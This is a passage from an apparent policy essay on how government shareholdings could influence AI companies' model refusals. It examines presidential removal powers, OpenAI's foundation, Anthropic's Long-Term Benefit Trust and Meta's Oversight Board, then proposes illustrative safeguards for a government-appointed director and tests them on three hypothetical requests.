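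State control would also weaken the company's legal defenses. Anthropic could sue because it was a private speaker. An arm of the government has no First Amendment rights against that government, so a lab that became part of the government would lose the argument Anthropic won with in Lin's court.

### Whether the president could dismiss the commissioners

Under the Sanders bill, much would depend on the commissioners who vote the government's shares. The president could remove them only for cause, under the same wording that applies to members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for FTC members in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

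*Trump v. Slaughter* directly challenges that precedent. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming she had done anything wrong. That September, the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. The administration argued that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, including the power to dismiss those who exercise it. Most justices seemed sympathetic to that argument at the hearing in December 2025.

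On the administration's theory, the bill's limit on removal would be void. A body that votes federal shares and chooses directors to carry out public goals is at least as executive as the Federal Trade Commission. Supporters could point to the Federal Reserve, on which the bill's commission is modeled. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and suggested that limits on removing its governors might be treated differently. But the bill's commission would sit inside the Treasury and have none of the Fed's history, so the word "uniquely" weakens the comparison.

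If the limit failed, a president could dismiss only the commissioners who had voted against the president's wishes. Replacements would still have to come from the congressional leaders' lists and win Senate approval, which would slow a president whose opponents controlled Congress. The remaining commissioners would know why their colleagues had been dismissed, and they could then remove directors who resisted the president. The new directors could replace a chief executive who wouldn't change the model's refusals.

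Congress might do better to protect the directors below the commission. It could copy the rule that saved Voice of America's director and require an independent body's consent before the commission removed a director mid-term. This might still fail if a court considered the company part of the government, because its directors might then count as federal officers, and a president could claim the power to dismiss them too.

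## Safeguards inside AI companies, tested on a government seat

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body, separate from ordinary shareholders, that chooses most or all of the directors. If a government bought a small stake, these bodies could keep its candidate off the board. They have less control over a model's refusals, because neither generally has to approve changes to the model specification.

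### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI through a special class of stock in the for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring in return for a set of commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

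Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. A government with 5% of the shares therefore couldn't elect a director. The foundation would have to appoint the government's candidate itself or give up its exclusive right to appoint directors. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up that right, so a state official would have time to examine the proposed federal seat.

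The company also needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, which work like the reserved matters at U.S. Steel. They include changing the company's mission, selling its main assets and creating most new kinds of stock with voting rights in director elections, but not amending the Model Spec.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to controlling model behavior. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and a contract effectively gives it the right to approve actions that concern safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't serve on that board. A government-appointed director on the company's board would have no vote on this committee unless the foundation also put that person on its own board.

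The committee could presumably demand a new rule that the model refuse certain requests about pathogens before a release, or object to the removal of an old one. A rule on how ChatGPT discusses elections would probably fall outside its remit. So nobody outside management has to approve changes to most of the Model Spec.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. A government-appointed director couldn't argue for an early release on the grounds that it would raise the value of the Treasury's shares, or for dropping a safety refusal on the grounds that it was losing the company military contracts. The director could still argue that helping the military served the mission, because the mission is broad enough to allow that argument.

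The attorneys general have continuing influence over OpenAI without a board seat. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice. The office will also receive advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. None of this gives it a veto, but California can take a dispute over the undertakings to court. In one vague undertaking about the models' effects on users, OpenAI says it will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

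OpenAI and the office agree on an agenda before these meetings, but the memorandum doesn't require either of them to publish it or to record what officials ask for. Both attorneys general are elected, and one of them could use a meeting to complain about a chatbot's answers on abortion.

Critics doubt that the foundation would ever overrule the company. The undertakings require only two of its directors to stay off the company's board, so the same people can fill most of the seats on both. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the for-profit side could end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam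 Altman in 2023, but his return within five days tends to support Weissman's view. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain still called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, mainly because of the rule on safety decisions.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses a special share to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to go public. The Sanders bill's tax on stock could therefore weaken the trust.

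The trust has five seats, and its trustees choose their own successors. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined. The other three trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

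A vacancy can leave the trust without a majority. Before the share sale, the trust chose the directors for four of the seven board seats, but one of those four had been empty since May, as the pseudonymous loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

A small public shareholder couldn't win a seat on this board with its own votes either. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote, so it also decides the seats that the trust doesn't fill. A government with 5% of the ordinary voting shares would have only about 2.5% of the vote on those seats. Its votes would count for more if the founders fell out, because the special share would then be voted in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

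The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any shareholder trying to win board seats.

A government that owned stock could also gain influence by helping to change the trust. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The 2023 design also let groups of stockholders enforce the trust's terms if they had held enough equity for long enough, and a government might have met those conditions.

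Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees get a class of stock that votes only on limited matters, and that they lose it if they join a rival. A government that wanted to remove the trust would then need to win over the founders and employees, and pressuring the company would probably work better than buying more shares.

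Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized the secrecy of the trust's terms. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement as an exhibit to the filing.

The trustees have no say over individual refusals. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors who care about Claude's constitution, and they comment at the end of the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026). The board has a safety and risk committee, but no published rule appears to require that the committee, or any other outsider, approve amendments to the constitution. In October the committee had two members, the chief executive of Novartis and a former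 official in Trump's White House. A government-appointed director who joined them would have a third of its votes.

### How far Meta follows its Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than either lab by letting outsiders overrule it on content. Its Oversight Board, a panel of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, has heard appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, normally within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond within 60 days but can reject them.

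By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had carried out or was working on roughly three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record, though it includes partial and unfinished changes and counts a small clarification the same as a major reform. The board also reviews very little of what Meta does. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and decided about 50 cases.

In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Only the order to remove the video was binding. Meta complied with it but refused to suspend the accounts. Cambodia's government barred the board's members from the country.

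In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking program. It didn't need the consent of its Oversight Board. Three months later, the board criticized the changes as hasty.

That limit would matter more at an AI company. Taking down a post solves the problem with that post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time somebody asks. An outside body would need binding power over the specification, the system prompts or the training, and Meta has never given its Oversight Board binding power over its rules. Meta also pays for the trust that funds the board, and it signed its consent when the trustees amended the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023).

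### Terms for one government-appointed director

The terms below are an illustration, and no government or company has proposed them. In this example, a government owns 5% of an AI company, which has agreed to give it one of nine board seats.

1. State-linked directors may fill at most a third of the seats on the board or on any committee.
2. The director may not seek or take instructions from anyone in government, and nobody in government may give them.
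3. Within seven days, the company publishes every request from the director or an official about what a model should answer or refuse, or when to release it. It may leave out dangerous technical details.
4. The company announces any change to its specification, system prompts or filters that affects refusals 30 days before making it. It may make urgent safety fixes at once and announce them within seven days.
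5. The director takes no part in decisions about how models treat political subjects, or about anything the government is regulating.
6. The director serves a single four-year term, and the government can't end it early.

The first term is Germany's one-third limit, the second resembles the BBC's rule, and the third follows Norway's practice of acting openly as an owner.

To stop shareholders from deleting the terms, OpenAI could add deletion to the decisions that need its foundation's approval, and Anthropic could give its trust a similar veto. Employees would also need a right to enforce the terms in court.

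### Three requests

This table applies the terms to three requests that a government-appointed director might make.

| Term | Decline questions about a disputed election | Remove a refusal that hinders a military customer | Delay a release after failed safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third cap | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No instructions | Stops it if an official is behind it and someone can prove it | Stops the director from acting for the customer, who can still ask directly | Stops the government's testers from asking the director to act |
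| Public log | Exposes it within a week | Exposes it, without sensitive details | Exposes it, mostly harmlessly |
| 30 days' notice | Delays the new refusal | Delays the removal | No effect on the delay, but could slow a fix that isn't urgent |
| Recusal | Stops the director | No effect | Stops the director if regulators are reviewing the release |
| Fixed term | Protects a director who won't make the request | Protects a director who won't make the request | Protects a director who asks for the delay |

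Suppose the losing side disputes a close presidential election, and the director privately asks the chief executive to have the chatbot decline all questions about the result until the courts rule. The director may sincerely believe this would prevent violence. The ban on instructions adds little, because an appointee who shares the government's politics can make this request without being told to. Recusal helps more because it makes the request itself a breach, which the log then makes public.

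If the chief executive agreed anyway, the chatbot would have to keep answering for another 30 days. American states have only about five weeks after a presidential election to certify their electors, so most of the dispute would be over by then. But the chief executive could avoid the wait by using the exception for urgent safety fixes and describing the new refusal as an emergency measure against riots, so the exception should exclude political subjects.

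Recusal would also stop the director from passing on an election office's complaint that the chatbot was giving voters the wrong date. This is a small loss, because the office could write to the company directly. The company would log the letter and could correct the date the same day, since a correction doesn't change what the model refuses.

The second request is harder to stop. Suppose a military laboratory finds that the model won't help it design protection against nerve agents, and the government's director asks the company to remove the refusal. No term prevents this if the director acts without instructions. The director can even vote on the change, because the subject isn't party politics and the government is a customer here rather than a regulator.

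The laboratory may have a good case, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when Claude declined its prompts. But the company should judge that case as it would any other customer's, which is hard when the customer's appointee sits on the board. Extending recusal to the company's dealings with the government would solve this, and the laboratory could still negotiate with the company directly. At OpenAI, the safety committee might also have to approve the change. At Anthropic, the decision would apparently stay with management and the board.

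The notice term would need adjusting for military versions such as Claude Gov, because a public list of the weapons questions a model had started to answer could help an enemy. The company could instead announce that it had changed the refusals and give the details only to a safety committee.

In the third case, a government testing institute finds that a new model gives novices too much help with biological weapons, and the director asks the board for a three-month delay. Many supporters of public directors would want a director to do this, but it could conflict with the terms. If the institute's tests are part of a government review of the release, the director must leave the room. If the institute asked the director to push for the delay, it broke the ban on instructions.

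Letting the director vote for delays but not against them would be a risky fix, because officials who wanted gentler answers about tariffs from the company's model could have their director raise one safety worry after another until the company gave in. It would be better to send the test results to a body like OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release. The director could add a written opinion to the log. The ban on instructions should also let testers send the director their findings, as long as the testers don't recommend how to vote.

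The fixed term is most useful in this third case. A government that owns 5% of the company may lose money when a release is delayed, and a director it could dismiss might keep quiet about the tests.

The cap does not affect any of the requests because one director in nine is well below a third. It would start to matter if the government gained more seats.

### The objection that staff would stay in charge

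These terms keep an elected government's appointee out of decisions about political content and leave those decisions to unelected company staff, even though hundreds of millions of people may use the resulting model. Popular AI raises this worry about Anthropic, where a small group's judgments on safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years, and where buying shares or a subscription gives outsiders no real say. The trust doesn't solve the problem, because voters don't choose the trustees.

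The best reply is that the terms mainly restrict private influence. Congress could still pass a law on what models must refuse, after a public debate and subject to the courts. Officials could criticize the specification in public, or write to the company and have their letter recorded in the log. The attorneys general obtained OpenAI's undertakings in signed documents that anyone can read. A director's private request to the chief executive would be no more democratic than a decision by the staff, because voters can't hold a government responsible for a request they don't know about.

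The reply works less well for decisions that no legislature will consider, such as how much sympathy a chatbot shows for each side in a strike. The First Amendment would also stop Congress from dictating many of these answers. The company's staff would still make these decisions, and people who disagreed could only complain or switch to another chatbot. A company could improve on this by inviting public comments during the 30 days' notice and replying to the main ones, as American agencies do with draft regulations. It would not have to follow the comments, just as Meta can turn down its Oversight Board's recommendations.
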